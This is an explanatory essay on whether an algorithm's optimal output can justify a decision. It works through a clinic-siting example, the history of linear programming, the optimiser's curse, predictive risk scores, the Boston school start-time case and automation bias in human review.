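# Treating an algorithm's optimal output as the justification for a decision

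## From an optimised output to a decision

In mathematical optimisation, an analyst lists the options, specifies which are allowed and how to score them, and a computer calculates which one scores best. Delivery firms use it to plan routes, and armies and transport authorities also use it for planning. Machine learning, in which a computer fits a model to past records, uses the same mathematics, since training a model means searching for the version that makes the smallest errors. Courts use such models to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, and employers use them to sort job applicants.

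Either kind of calculation produces an output, and people must then decide whether to act on it. Very often they do, and when asked why, they cite the output. Operational researchers have argued since the 1970s about whether, and in which cases, that is a good enough answer, and computer scientists and lawyers later took up the question.

### The parts of an optimisation model

Suppose that a health authority wants to open one clinic and has three possible sites. (The figures are invented.)

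| Site | Residents within a 30-minute drive | Cost | Households without a car within walking distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| North | 42,000 | £5.1 million | 3,000 |
| Station | 38,000 | £3.8 million | 4,000 |
| Harbour | 31,000 | £2.9 million | 7,000 |

The *decision variable* is what the authority chooses, here the site. The *objective function* is the quantity it wants to maximise (or, in other problems, minimise). Suppose the planners choose the number of residents within a 30-minute drive. A *constraint* is a condition an option must meet to be considered, and here the cost may not exceed £4 million. North fails that condition. Station reaches more people than the other remaining site, so it is the *optimum*, the option that scores best on the objective function among those the constraints allow.

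Laufer, Gilbert and Nissenbaum (2023), in *Optimization's Neglected Normative Commitments*, give the general form of an optimisation problem: choose *x* to maximise *f(x)*, subject to inequality constraints *g(x)* ≤ 0 and equality constraints *h(x)* = 0. In the clinic example, *x* is the site, *f(x)* is the number of residents, and the only constraint function, *g(x)*, is the cost minus £4 million. Somebody had to choose each of these. With a budget of £5.5 million the optimum would be North, and if the planners had counted households without a car instead of residents, it would be Harbour.

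### Three kinds of output

The solution to the clinic model is an action, building at Station. Most models that now inform decisions about individual people work differently.

A hospital that wants to reduce missed appointments might buy a model that gives each patient a score, say 0.08, meaning an estimated 8 per cent chance of not turning up. To build it, developers pick a *target variable*, the measurable outcome the model will predict, which is often a stand-in for what the hospital cares about. They then adjust the model's internal numbers until its predictions match past records as closely as possible. Laufer and colleagues illustrate this with the simplest case, fitting a straight line to a cloud of points. The decision variables are the slope and intercept, and the objective is to minimise the sum of the squared gaps between the line and the data. The solution is the line that best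 fits the records as a whole, and the calculation does not compare the things the hospital could do for a particular patient.

To turn a score into an action, someone has to add a cut-off, such as telephoning every patient who scores above a certain number. The resulting recommendation depends on facts that the score does not contain. If a call costs £3, an empty slot costs £60 and a call always brings the patient in, then calling pays whenever the chance of a missed appointment exceeds 3/60, or 5 per cent. If calls work only half the time, the break-even point doubles to 10 per cent. The patient with a score of 0.08 gets a call on the first assumption but not on the second, although the model and its accuracy have not changed.

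Scores also differ in what they predict. In *Against Predictive Optimization*, Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) compare several ways a college might automate admissions. The college could hand-code a rule, such as a minimum test score plus one extracurricular activity. It could train a model on its admissions officers' past decisions, but a low error would mean only that the model agrees with the officers, whether or not they decided well. Or it could train a model to predict each applicant's first-year average grade and admit those with the highest predictions. Wang and colleagues use the term "predictive optimization" only for this last design, in which machine learning predicts an individual's future outcome and an institution bases its decision about that person on the prediction.

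*Optimised output* here means an optimum, or a score or recommendation from a model that developers fitted to minimise error. A chatbot's classification does not strictly qualify. Suppose a manager pastes an expense claim into a chatbot, asks whether it looks fraudulent and gets the reply "likely fraudulent". Usually, nobody has fitted the chatbot to records of which claims proved fraudulent or specified a set of permitted actions, and "likely" corresponds to no known error rate unless somebody measures one. But the manager can still use the reply as she would use a fraud score, giving it as her reason for opening an investigation and citing it when the employee objects.

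### The sixth neglected problem

Laufer and colleagues follow an optimisation from the first modelling choices to its use in the world and list six problems that people tend to neglect along the way:

1. **Misspecified values.** Modellers leave something that matters out of the model, or put it in the wrong place. A shirt maker that minimises the cost of its textiles may end up buying from a factory with dangerous working conditions.
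2. **Problematic decision boundaries.** Modellers treat connected decisions as separate. A transport authority may fix its carpool lanes first and its road tolls afterwards, although each affects the other. Predictive policing software can send officers back to the neighbourhoods where police recorded crime before, and so shape the next round of records.
3. **Neglect of multiple agents.** The objective reflects the interests of a few. A company board without union members may rank dividends above pay.
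4. **Mislabelling and mismeasurement.** A widely used American algorithm for allocating health services predicted patients' future costs in place of their needs, and as a result recommended extra care for too few Black patients.
5. **Faulty solution steps.** Analysts simplify a problem so that a computer can solve it, then call the answer "optimal" without saying how far it may lie from the true optimum.
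6. **"Optimal" as a justification.** People assume that an optimal decision is an ethically justified one.

The sixth problem, the one at issue here, differs from the rest because it arises after the calculation ends, in what people take the result to show. Better data can correct a mismeasured variable and a better algorithm can replace a crude approximation, but no improvement to the model removes this problem. Laufer and colleagues argue this from the logic of optimisation and from how people use the word "optimal". They do not measure how often people make the inference, and they cite no documented case of it, so their paper shows that the inference is faulty but not how common it is.

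Station scores best on this model, and anyone with the table can check that calculation. To justify building there, the authority must also accept that driving time is the right measure of access, that the £4 million limit is a real limit, that the figures are sound and the list of sites complete, and that nothing outside the table counts against Station. The calculation doesn't establish any of these assumptions, though all of them may be true, and in a well-run planning department many probably are.

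A *warrant* here is what entitles someone both to act on a conclusion and to defend the act to others. If residents of the harbour district ask why they must take two buses to see a nurse, the answer "Station had the highest score" explains how the authority compared the sites but not why the comparison left them out. An output may well form part of a warrant, and for some decisions it may be nearly all of it. For example, a courier firm whose route planner has performed well for years hardly needs a further reason to follow its directions.

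*Contextual review* means examining a particular case before acting, including facts and purposes that the model does not represent. An official might visit Station and learn that the landlord plans to sell the building next year, or recall that the council voted for the clinic because elderly people near the harbour had no doctor. If she then recommends Harbour, that is an *override*, a human decision that departs from the model's recommendation. Overrides can make a decision better or worse. Review can also fail when the reviewer approves the output without checking it against anything else, a tendency psychologists call automation bias.

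### Where the habit came from

Linear programming, the oldest widely used form of optimisation, grew out of planning during the Second World War but dates from 1947. George Dantzig, the American mathematician who devised it, had spent the war at the Pentagon working on military plans with desk calculators. In 1946 colleagues there challenged him to mechanise the work so that he could compute a schedule of deployment, training and supply more quickly. Dantzig recalls in *Linear Programming* (2002) that his first model had no objective function. Planners then did not state broad goals explicitly, because they could not compute which plan served a goal best.

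He explains why with the small problem of assigning 70 men to 70 jobs so that the total value of the pairings is as large as possible. There are 70 factorial possible assignments, which is more than 10 to the power of 100 and too many for any computer to check one at a time. Planners therefore relied on the "experience" and "mature judgment" of leaders, who issued ground rules that reduced the choices. By mid-1947 Dantzig had decided to replace the ground rules with an explicit objective function. That summer he proposed the simplex method, which finds the optimum of such a model without trying every option. His Air Force group took the name Project SCOOP (Scientific Computation of Optimum Programs) in October 1948, according to INFORMS (2007), the American professional society for the field.

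This was a real advance, because a written objective can be inspected and debated in a way that a general's experience cannot. But from the start the optimum replaced somebody's judgement, and people could easily give it the same authority. In *Reminiscences About the Origins of Linear Programming*, Dantzig (1983) contrasts the new method with ordinary planning, which he observes tends to be ad hoc because of the many special-interest groups involved.

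The founders of linear programming knew its limits. When Dantzig first presented it to the Econometric Society, the statistician Harold Hotelling objected that the world is nonlinear. John von Neumann replied on Dantzig's behalf, but made only a conditional claim. Dantzig had stated his axioms, and people should use the method only if their application satisfied them. Dantzig later conceded that Hotelling was right about the world, but added that linear inequalities can approximate most of the nonlinear relations that planners meet.

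Operational research, the wider discipline that took up these tools, began in Britain in the late 1930s, when scientists applied their methods to military operations. After the war its practitioners moved into government and industry. Ormerod and Ulrich (2013) observe in *Operational research and ethics* that wartime analysts and commanders broadly agreed on the aim, and that practitioners in peacetime went on assuming that society shared the aims they worked for, paying little attention to the loss of that earlier agreement. An analyst who takes the goal as settled has only the means left to discuss, and an optimum seems to settle the choice of means.

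The best-known attack came from Russell Ackoff, an American pioneer of operations research. His textbook with Sasieni, *Fundamentals of Operations Research*, had taught that optimal values improve a system only so far as the model describes it accurately. By the late 1970s he thought the profession had stopped heeding such warnings. *The Future of Operational Research is Past* (Ackoff, 1979) faulted both the profession's concept of optimisation and its pursuit of objectivity. He argued that managers face "messes", tangles of changing problems in which the parties want different things, and that analysts were picking and distorting problems to suit their favourite techniques.

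Pidd (2001), in *The futures of OR*, a presidential address to the British Operational Research Society, reviewed how the critique had fared. The critique encouraged "soft" methods in Britain, which help the people involved work out what the problem is, but large optimisation models also flourished, for instance in airline-style dynamic pricing, where Ackoff had seen little future for them. Pidd worried that a purely mathematical picture of the discipline allows rationality to be used as a weapon. On this view, if the analysis contains no mistakes, its result must be correct, anyone who disagrees must be irrational, and the only task left is to sell the solution. He called this picture almost a parody, and the evidence supports him. A commission of the society reported in 1986 that practitioners made little explicit use of the classic mathematical techniques and thought political skill essential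 to getting anything done. Machol (1974), in *Principles of Operations Research*, had already written that practitioners seldom have a problem defined well enough to recognise an optimum. So the habit of treating the optimum as the decision was probably always stronger in lecture rooms and sales pitches than among people who had to carry out the decisions.

With machine learning, the habit of justifying a decision by an algorithm's optimal output spread to decisions about individuals, on a scale that operational research had seldom reached. *The Irrational Decision* (Recht, 2026) traces the mathematical methods from wartime research into fields as different as economics and health care. Dantzig's planners had to write down an aim for the plan itself, whereas the developers of a risk score write down an aim for the model, which is to predict a target variable accurately. The organisation that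 uses the score may never state its own aim.

Wang and colleagues describe why officials find this attractive. Opponents can call a committee's rule subjective because it reflects the members' opinions, whereas a rule that a computer derived from thousands of past cases appears to reflect patterns in the world and seems to spare policymakers the work of arguing about criteria. Wang and colleagues criticise the practice severely, but they see some basis for its appeal. Human judgement is noisy, costly and often biased, and bureaucratic rules are crude and officials rarely test them. They grant that an idealised predictive system would do better on most of these counts.

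## What an optimum proves and what it leaves open

In the clinic example, the authority can truthfully call Station the optimal site. Laufer and colleagues give three arguments that calling a choice optimal does not by itself justify it, and the example is small enough to test them on.

### Three arguments against the bare word

One argument is that "optimal" is incomplete without a stated goal. An "optimal workforce strategy" might be the cheapest one or the one that loses the fewest staff, and the phrase doesn't specify which. Sometimes the goal is clear from context, since a team that "optimises its draft picks" presumably wants to win matches. But in admissions, sentencing and urban policy, people disagree about the goal, and Laufer and colleagues regard using the word there without stating one as a category error. An authority can easily avoid this by saying "optimal for residents within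 a 30-minute drive, at a cost of no more than £4 million", which also makes the claim sound less final.

Reversing the objective also shows that being optimal does not by itself justify a choice. With the same sites, budget and data, the site that puts the fewest residents within a 30-minute drive is Harbour, with 31,000 against Station's 38,000. Harbour is as optimal for this objective as Station was for the original one, even though a clinic is meant to be easy to reach. A computer solves both problems in the same way, because minimising a quantity is the same as maximising its negative. The reason to choose Station is therefore the value of reaching more people.

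Any decision is the optimum of some problem. Suppose the chief executive has already promised the clinic to North. An analyst can make North the only allowed option, or keep all three sites and define an objective function that equals 1 for North and 0 for the others. Both are well-formed optimisation problems with exact solutions. Nobody would present anything so crude, but a modeller can get the same result with inputs that look reasonable, here by raising the budget to £5.1 million. Organisations may in this way fit a model to a decision they have already made.

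This argument does not prove that optima are worthless. Any conclusion follows from some set of premises, which is a reason to examine a valid argument's premises rather than ignore the argument. If the planners chose their measure of access and defended it in public before comparing the sites, they had little chance to pick a measure that favored a particular site.

Planners need a defence of their objective that would hold whichever site came out on top. Stating the objective in advance is good evidence that they have such a defence, but the objective may still be a bad one. Planners can also improve an objective after seeing the result, for example by revising it because they notice that their model ignored the 7,000 carless households near Harbour.

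Given such a defence, an optimum supplies a conditional reason for choosing Station. If the model's assumptions hold, no allowed option does better. Dantzig's planners could not have established a comparable result for 70 men and 70 jobs by experience alone. Anyone who prefers Harbour now knows to dispute the objective, a constraint, the data or the list of sites. They also know that, on the authority's measure, Harbour would put 7,000 fewer people within reach of the clinic. A councillor who wonders whether the budget is too tight can see that another £1.1 million would make North affordable and reach 4,000 more people.

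### From a score to an action

A predictive score supports less than this, because it does not rank any actions. As with the hospital's telephone calls, the choice of action also depends on costs, and the general rule takes two lines of algebra. Let *p* be the probability of the bad outcome, *C* the cost of acting when it would not have happened anyway, and *L* the cost of failing to act when it does happen. Acting then costs (1 − *p*)*C* on average, and not acting costs *pL*. Acting is cheaper when (1 − *p*)*C* is less than *pL*, which rearranges to

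*p* > *C* / (*C* + *L*)

For the telephone call, *C* is £3 and *L* is £57 (the cost of the empty slot minus the £3 saved by not ringing), which gives the same 5 per cent as before.

Suppose a school has a pupil with a score of 0.3 for dropping out. If wrongly stepping in and wrongly doing nothing are equally bad, the cut-off is 0.5 and the school leaves him alone. If wrongly doing nothing is four times as bad, the cut-off is 0.2 and the school steps in.

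*C* and *L* are judgements about how bad each kind of mistake is, so nobody can read them off the training data. The person who makes these judgements often does not suffer the consequences. When a court detains a defendant who would have caused no trouble, the defendant bears *C* in lost wages and time in a cell. Wang and colleagues observe that for most uses of predictive models there is no consensus on how to weigh the two kinds of error. An official who says "the model flagged him" has either not weighed them or let the software vendor do it for her.

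The formula also assumes that *p* matches the actual rate of the outcome, so that about 30 of every 100 people who score 0.3 go on to have it. This assumption can fail when a tool is used in a new place. Developers built the Public Safety Assessment, an American pre-trial risk tool, on 1.5 million cases from 300 jurisdictions. Yet Wang and colleagues report that in some of the places that use it, the rate of violent reoffending is less than a tenth of the rate in the training data. Courts there detain too many people if they keep the original cut-off, even when the costs used to set it were sensible.

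### The optimiser's curse

Choosing the option with the highest estimate can favor overestimates, even when everyone has been careful. Suppose a foundation compares ten projects, each of which would yield 100 units of benefit. Its analysts estimate the projects separately, and their errors are independent and normally distributed, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 10. The foundation funds the project with the highest estimate. That estimate averages about 115, because the largest of ten draws from a normal distribution is on average about 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, but the project delivers only 100. With thirty projects, the highest estimate would average about 120, so comparing more projects increases the expected shortfall.

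In 2006 two decision analysts at Duke University, James Smith and Robert Winkler, named this effect the optimiser's curse. The winning estimate is the largest, so it is at least as high as the estimate for the truly best option, which is correct on average. Even though each estimate is unbiased on its own, the winning one is therefore, on average, at least as high as the true value of the best option, and the option that the foundation chose cannot be worth more than that.

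Their paper also simulated three options with errors of standard deviation 1. When all three are worth the same, the option with the highest estimate falls short of that estimate by 0.85 on average. The shortfall shrinks as the true values move apart, but more slowly than the paper first reported. Smith and Winkler's (2007) *Correction to* the article acknowledged an error in the simulation that a consultant had pointed out. The corrected shortfall is 0.54, up from 0.22, when neighbouring options differ by one standard deviation in true value, and 0.21, up from 0.05, when they differ by two.

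In the same table, taking the highest estimate picks the best of the three options 73 per cent of the time at a separation of one standard deviation, and 92 per cent at two. In these cases the curse distorts the estimate more than it harms the choice. *Valuing Winners* (2026), a paper on experiments that compare several treatments and adopt the best performer, distinguishes between identifying the best treatment and estimating how much the chosen one will deliver. The right statistical correction depends on which of these an organisation wants. Practitioners need an accurate estimate of the chosen treatment's effect to justify deploying it. Suppose the foundation's existing programme yields 110. An expected yield of 115 from the new one would seem a good reason to switch, but 115 is an overestimate.

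The 2006 paper's remedy is to shrink each estimate towards the value one would have expected before measuring anything. Suppose the true values of such projects vary around a mean *m* with standard deviation *s*, and an estimate *V* has an error of standard deviation *e*. The corrected estimate is

α*V* + (1 − α)*m*, where α = 1 / (1 + (*e*/*s*)²)

If *m* is 100 and both standard deviations are 10, α is one half and an estimate of 120 becomes 110. The foundation's ten projects all have the same true value, so *s* is 0, α is 0 and every estimate becomes 100, the correct value.

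Shrinkage leaves the ranking of the estimates unchanged when they are all equally noisy, but it can change which one ranks first when some are much noisier than others. Suppose project A has an estimate of 120 with an error of 20, and project B has an estimate of 112 with an error of 5, again with *m* at 100 and *s* at 10. Then α is 0.2 for A and 0.8 for B, and the corrected estimates are 104 and 109.6. A foundation that skips the correction funds A, largely because A was measured less precisely.

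Investors ran into a version of this problem with a method devised by Harry Markowitz, an American economist, for computing the portfolio with the best trade-off between expected return and risk. According to Laufer and colleagues, practitioners who applied it did worse than human managers and even worse than people who put the same amount into every asset. The calculation put too much money into the assets with the largest estimation errors, because an overestimated return looks the same as a truly high one. The same bias arises whenever an analyst selects the decision that performs best on a sample of data. *Optimizer's Information Criterion* (2023) relates this bias to overfitting, in which a model fits noise in its training data along with the real patterns.

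The correction's weak point is that somebody must supply *m* and *s*. Hierarchical Bayesian methods estimate them from the whole set of options, assuming the options belong to one family. Smith and Winkler took this approach, as did a paper on decision trees a year later. Other researchers have cited that paper three times in two decades, according to the blog post *The optimizer's curse* (2026). If a project is unlike anything the foundation has funded before, there may be no family from which to estimate *m* and *s*.

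### When equally accurate models disagree

Many models can come close to the smallest achievable error yet classify the same person differently. Computer scientists call this *predictive multiplicity*. Suppose two hiring models each correctly classify 80 out of 100 applicants as suitable or unsuitable. If both misclassify the same 20 people, their results are identical, but if their mistakes don't overlap, they classify 40 people differently. For those 40, the result depends on which model the employer bought. The employer can't defend rejecting one of them by citing the model's accuracy, because the other model would have accepted that applicant and is just as accurate.

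Near-ties in accuracy occur in practice. COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to estimate a defendant's risk of reoffending, can use 137 features of each case. Wang and colleagues cite a study in which a linear model with two features was almost as accurate. This doesn't prove that the two models disagree about many defendants, which would take a person-by-person comparison. Research on models that predict missed court dates is closer to evidence of such disagreement. Wang and colleagues describe a finding that the uncertainty about each defendant is so large that people with the same true risk can end up in very different risk groups.

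A near-tie can also be useful, because it lets an organisation choose between models on other grounds with little loss of accuracy. FICO, the American credit-scoring company, found that its complex models were only slightly better than simpler regression models and kept the simpler ones because people could interpret them. That is a reason for FICO's choice of model, but it is a weaker reason to give a borrower who falls just below the cut-off when an equally good model would have put them just above it.

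Better prediction would reduce some of this arbitrariness, but it would also change how resources are divided between groups. Moon, Tamura and Guha (2026), in *The Accuracy Trap*, consider an agency that can help only the people with the highest risk scores, drawn from two groups whose average risk differs by Δ. Let *t* be the cut-off, which rises as help becomes scarcer, and let ρ measure how accurately the scores rank people by true risk. The ratio between the two groups' chances of selection then grows roughly as exp(*t*ρΔ). When help is very scarce, even a modest gain in accuracy can greatly increase the higher-risk group's advantage in selection.

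Whether this is a trap depends on what the agency is allocating. In the American breast cancer records that Moon and colleagues analysed, Black patients had a mean predicted five-year mortality of 0.418, against 0.325 for white patients. If the agency is allocating prompt treatment, a more accurate ranking gives more of it to the group at greater risk, which is presumably the aim. If it were allocating investigations of parents, the same mathematics would concentrate a burden on the group with the higher predicted risk. Moon and colleagues tested their formula by adding artificial noise to existing scores, so they have not observed an agency's allocations becoming more unequal after it bought a better model.

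### Predicting an outcome and changing it

The cut-off formula assumes that acting on a prediction prevents the harm. The computer scientist Jon Kleinberg and colleagues have argued that this assumption is safe for a large class of decisions, which they call "prediction policy problems". In their standard example, a person deciding whether to carry an umbrella needs only a good forecast, because carrying one has no effect on the chance of rain. If many public decisions are like this, a model trained on past records is enough, and slow, expensive studies of cause and effect are unnecessary.

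Wang and colleagues doubt that many uses of predictive optimisation are justified. They searched 387 reports, articles and web pages, found 47 apparent uses and studied eight of the most consequential. These included COMPAS, a child-maltreatment screening tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, and software for hiring, lending and life insurance. They tested each system against seven objections and found at least partial evidence for all 56 combinations. They conclude that whoever deploys such a system should bear the burden of proof.

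Some of the evidence is thinner than the full grid suggests. All seven entries for the life insurance tool are partial, meaning they rest on closely related systems or on Wang and colleagues' own analysis. Wang and colleagues also chose cases where the decisions were serious, so the results are weak evidence about milder uses. They find little to object to in a travel agency that predicts who might want a holiday.

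Their objection about intervention is the most relevant here. Two students may have the same high risk score for leaving college, one because she plans to move to another city and the other because he is failing his courses. Tutoring would help only him. Decisions can also change the predicted outcome. A court that sets higher bail because it expects reoffending can make reoffending more likely.

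Past decisions also affect the training data. One hospital model gave patients with asthma a lower risk of readmission because hospitals had tended to put them in intensive care, where they received better treatment. The prediction was correct under existing practice, but a hospital that gave asthma patients less attention because of it would have removed the cause of their low risk.

Kleinberg and colleagues' main example is hip and knee replacement for older Americans. They propose predicting which patients will die between one and twelve months after surgery, since these patients endure the operation and recovery for little benefit. They estimate that reallocating operations from the riskiest tenth of patients to lower-risk ones would avert 10,512 futile operations and redirect $158 million a year. It would also postpone surgery for 38,533 people who would not have died. Wang and colleagues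 object that the policy would therefore get about 80 per cent of the affected decisions wrong. They add that predicting death does not measure who would benefit most from surgery, since one patient may survive the year with severe complications and another may think a high risk worth taking.

The point about benefit is the stronger of the two. The cut-off formula shows that the error rate alone settles little. At a risk of about 21 per cent, postponing is still right on average if a futile operation is at least four times as bad as a needless delay, and it gives the place to somebody else who needs surgery. But judging whether a futile operation is that much worse requires knowing how much the operation would help these patients, which the mortality model was not designed to estimate. Wang and colleagues accept that their objection weakens if the proposal is to reallocate only the riskiest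 1 per cent of operations, but they report finding no real application in which a prediction alone was enough to identify the best intervention.

Systems built on predictions can nevertheless do good. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) collects evidence from several fields and finds mixed results. At Georgia State University, a six-year randomised trial found that a data-driven advising programme raised graduation rates by 7 percentage points. In Wisconsin, an observational study of a statewide system for flagging likely school dropouts suggested weak effects or none. The paper attributes such differences largely to how institutions build, evaluate and use the systems. The Georgia State trial measured what happened to students, so it is a much stronger defence of the programme than an accuracy figure for the underlying model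 would have been.

*All AI Models are Wrong, but Some are Optimal* (Anand, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) proves a mathematical version of this point for problems in which a controller makes a long series of decisions, such as running an indoor farm. The model that fits the data best does not necessarily lead to the best decisions, because a model only needs to rank the best action first. Suppose action A is worth 10 and action B is worth 9. A model that values them at 9.4 and 9.5 is close on both but picks B, while a model that values them at 15 and 12 is badly wrong about both but picks A. Anand and colleagues also show that ordinary fitting does produce optimal decisions for some classes of problem, but an organisation would have to check that its own problem belongs to one of them.

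### Predicting the wrong outcome

A model may also predict something other than what the decision-maker cares about. Courts want to know whether a defendant will commit a crime, but developers train risk tools on re-arrest data. Police in the United States arrest Black people more often than white people, even for offences that both groups commit at similar rates. A tool that predicts re-arrest accurately can therefore be inaccurate about crime. Coston, Kawakami and colleagues (2022) make this point in *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms*. They treat validity, meaning that a model predicts what its designers intend, as a precondition for asking whether the model is fair.

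A British case shows how the mismatch can change what a score justifies. The Department for Work and Pensions wanted to detect benefit fraud, which depends on the claimant's intent, and intent is hard to establish. According to *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (Coston, 2026), the department used inaccuracies in claims as a stand-in, and these include honest mistakes. A high score from such a model is a decent reason to check the form but a poor reason to suspect the claimant of fraud.

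Wang and colleagues argue that although social scientists often use imperfect stand-ins for what they want to measure, they mostly study aggregates, whereas a predictive tool applies the mismatch to individuals. Coston and colleagues cite a check on the Allegheny tool as an example of how to validate a measure. Developers trained the tool to predict whether a child would enter foster care, which depends on officials' decisions as well as on parents' behaviour. They then compared the scores with hospital records and found that children with high scores were also more likely to need hospital care for injuries later. This is evidence that the scores track harm to children, although it doesn't remove the worry that officials scrutinise some families more than others.

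Coston proposes a statistical test for one form of the problem. The analyst names an acceptable outcome, such as an applicant's later grades, and an unacceptable one, such as race, then tests whether the model predicts the acceptable one better. In her admissions example, the model passed for gender but not for race. A model that doesn't pass may still be valid, because there may be too little data to detect a difference. Passing rules out only one way that a model can predict the wrong thing.

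### School start times in Boston

In 2017 Boston's public schools tried to act on an optimum that was good by most technical standards. The schools start at different times so that one bus can serve several of them in a morning, and changing one school's start time can therefore affect the buses for others. The district wanted teenagers to start later, because early starts cut into their sleep, and younger children to go home before late afternoon. It also wanted to spend less on buses.

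Operations researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology built the model for Boston's school district. *Optimizing schools' start time and bus routes* (Bertsimas, Delarue and Martin, 2019) describes their routing algorithm, which let the district run 50 fewer buses and save about $5 million a year. The researchers then used the algorithm to estimate the transport cost of different timetables and searched for ones that served the district's aims well. In December 2017 the Boston School Committee unanimously approved a reform of start times.

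The modellers' later article, *Bus Routing Optimization Helps Boston Public Schools Design Better Policies* (2020), describes what followed. The new timetable would have cut the share of high-school students who started before 8 a.m. from 74 to 6 per cent, and the share of elementary pupils who finished after 4 p.m. from 33 to 15 per cent. It would also have changed the start times of 85 per cent of schools. Parents protested, especially those whose young children would start very early and finish in the early afternoon, while the parents were still at work. The district dropped the plan before the end of the month. The modellers attribute this to the size of the change and to vocal opposition from the school communities that would have lost out. They present their method as a way for a district to see the trade-offs among its priorities and then choose.

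None of this points to an error in the calculation. The district's main aims for pupils concerned the new hours themselves, while many parents objected to the disruption of changing to them. Families had arranged jobs and childcare around the old hours, and a timetable can score very well on sleep and bus costs while disrupting most of those arrangements. A planner could add a penalty for each change, but would have to decide how many hours of teenage sleep justify disrupting one family, because the solver cannot determine that figure.

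The protest doesn't show that the plan was wrong either. Parents knew if the plan would take away their childcare, but a 15-year-old who would have slept an hour longer was unlikely to come to a meeting to support it. By withdrawing the plan, the district kept a timetable under which about three-quarters of its high-school students started before 8 a.m., and that timetable also needed a justification.

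## Why reviewers accept an output, and when they do not

Boston's timetable had thousands of reviewers, since every family could work out how it would change their own mornings. Most outputs have only one reviewer, such as a radiologist, caseworker or judge, who has a few minutes to accept or change the recommendation. In experiments, such reviewers often follow advice they could have recognized as wrong. Studies in a university admissions office and in courts have found more resistance to such advice, and researchers have only partly tested the possible reasons for the difference.

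### Wrong advice and missing warnings

Suppose an insurer's software marks claims that look fraudulent. A clerk who refuses an honest claim because the software marked it, even though the receipts are in order, makes an *error of commission*, which means following wrong advice. A clerk who pays a forged claim because the software did not mark it makes an *error of omission*, which means missing a problem the system did not mark. Errors of omission are harder to discover because nobody reopens an unmarked claim.

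*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviews experiments on automation bias and *complacency*, in which an operator stops monitoring a machine closely enough, and traces both to how people divide their attention. Complacency appears when people have several tasks at once and the ones they do by hand compete with the automated one. For example, a clerk may have to answer the telephone and serve a queue while reviewing claims that software has already screened for fraud. She attends to the work that nothing else will do, and may never compare the receipts with the claim, even if she doesn't believe the software is infallible.

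Earlier researchers treated automation bias as a flaw in judgement. Parasuraman and Manzey argue that it also depends on attention, much as complacency does. The studies they reviewed found both problems in experts as well as novices. Simple practice did not overcome complacency, and neither training nor instructions prevented automation bias. If that is right, telling reviewers to be careful will achieve little.

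Reviewers also gain less from checking a more reliable system. Suppose the clerk handles 200 claims a week and a full check takes ten minutes. If the software errs on one claim in ten, the clerk can find 20 errors by checking every claim, which takes 2,000 minutes. If it errs on one claim in 200, the same work turns up only one error. A sensible clerk will check less as the software improves, and will probably miss the rare error. The insurer may still be better off, since the better software would let through about one error a week with no checking at all, while a clerk who caught 18 of the worse software's 20 errors would miss two.

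Experiments fit this reasoning. In a review cited by Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin in *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), David Lyell and Enrico Coiera found that people made more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate aid than with one whose accuracy varied. In *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, Wickens, Clegg and colleagues studied the first failure of an aid that has repeatedly worked, when the danger should be greatest. They distinguished failures that give wrong advice from failures that give none.

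### Justified trust, appreciation and aversion

A reviewer can accept an output without showing automation bias. If the software is right on 199 claims in 200 and the file contains no other evidence, a clerk who accepts its verdict shows *justified trust*, even on the one claim where the verdict is wrong. She shows automation bias only if the file contains receipts that would have exposed the mistake and she did not check them. To demonstrate automation bias, an experimenter must therefore show that participants could have detected the error.

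*Algorithm appreciation* is a tendency to give an algorithm's advice more weight than equally good advice from a person. *Algorithm aversion* is a tendency to discount an algorithm's advice, typically after seeing the algorithm make a mistake, even when it still does better than the human alternative. Aversion can do as much harm as excessive trust. Kahn and colleagues give the example of the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification.

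Sele and Chugunova (2024), in *Putting a human in the loop*, found both appreciation and poor monitoring in one experiment. They asked 292 people, most of them students in Zurich, to predict how American high-school pupils had ranked in a national mathematics test. Participants saw nine facts about each pupil, such as family background and favourite subject, and chose whether to take advice from a statistical model or from another person. The researchers told them that both sources were wrong by 15 to 20 percentiles on average, and the two sources' predictions never differed by more than two percentiles for any pupil. Participants who had to submit the advice unchanged still chose the model 66 per cent of the time. Among those allowed to adjust it, the share was 7 percentage points higher.

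The second group changed 63 per cent of the recommendations, so they were not simply approving what they received. But they changed only 60 per cent of the worst ones, which were at least 26 percentiles off, compared with 64 per cent of the others. When they changed a recommendation, they moved the worst ones by 9.6 percentiles on average and the others by 11.3. Their final predictions were off by 18.0 percentiles, compared with 17.4 in the group that could change nothing.

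Participants corrected large errors less than small ones, which counts against relying on a human monitor to catch serious mistakes but is weaker evidence of automation bias. Participants had the same nine facts about each pupil as the model, so nothing on the screen showed when a pupil had done far better than those facts suggested. The pattern also appeared when the advice came from a person. The source affected only the size of the corrections, and only slightly. When participants changed a recommendation, they moved it about 0.9 percentiles further if it came from a person.

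### Experiments with faulty advice

Reading a mammogram is a better test because the radiologist can see the evidence. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms to classify on the standard scale of suspicion. Each came with a suggested category, supposedly from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the system's credibility. The researchers made 12 of the remaining 40 wrong.

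| Experience of reader | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These very large effects appeared among people reading the kind of image they read for a living. They do not show how often radiologists make such errors at work. The AI product was fictitious, the readers were not accountable to any patients, and a real tool that was wrong on 12 of 40 cases would soon lose the trust it had gained on the first ten.

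Studies of other clinical advice have found similar results. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a paper on medical education, reports a simulated diagnostic study of 223 health professionals in which correct AI support greatly improved decisions and incorrect support made them worse than no support. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* describes a randomised trial with a large language model in which physicians showed significant automation bias in their diagnoses, even when the model was wrong.

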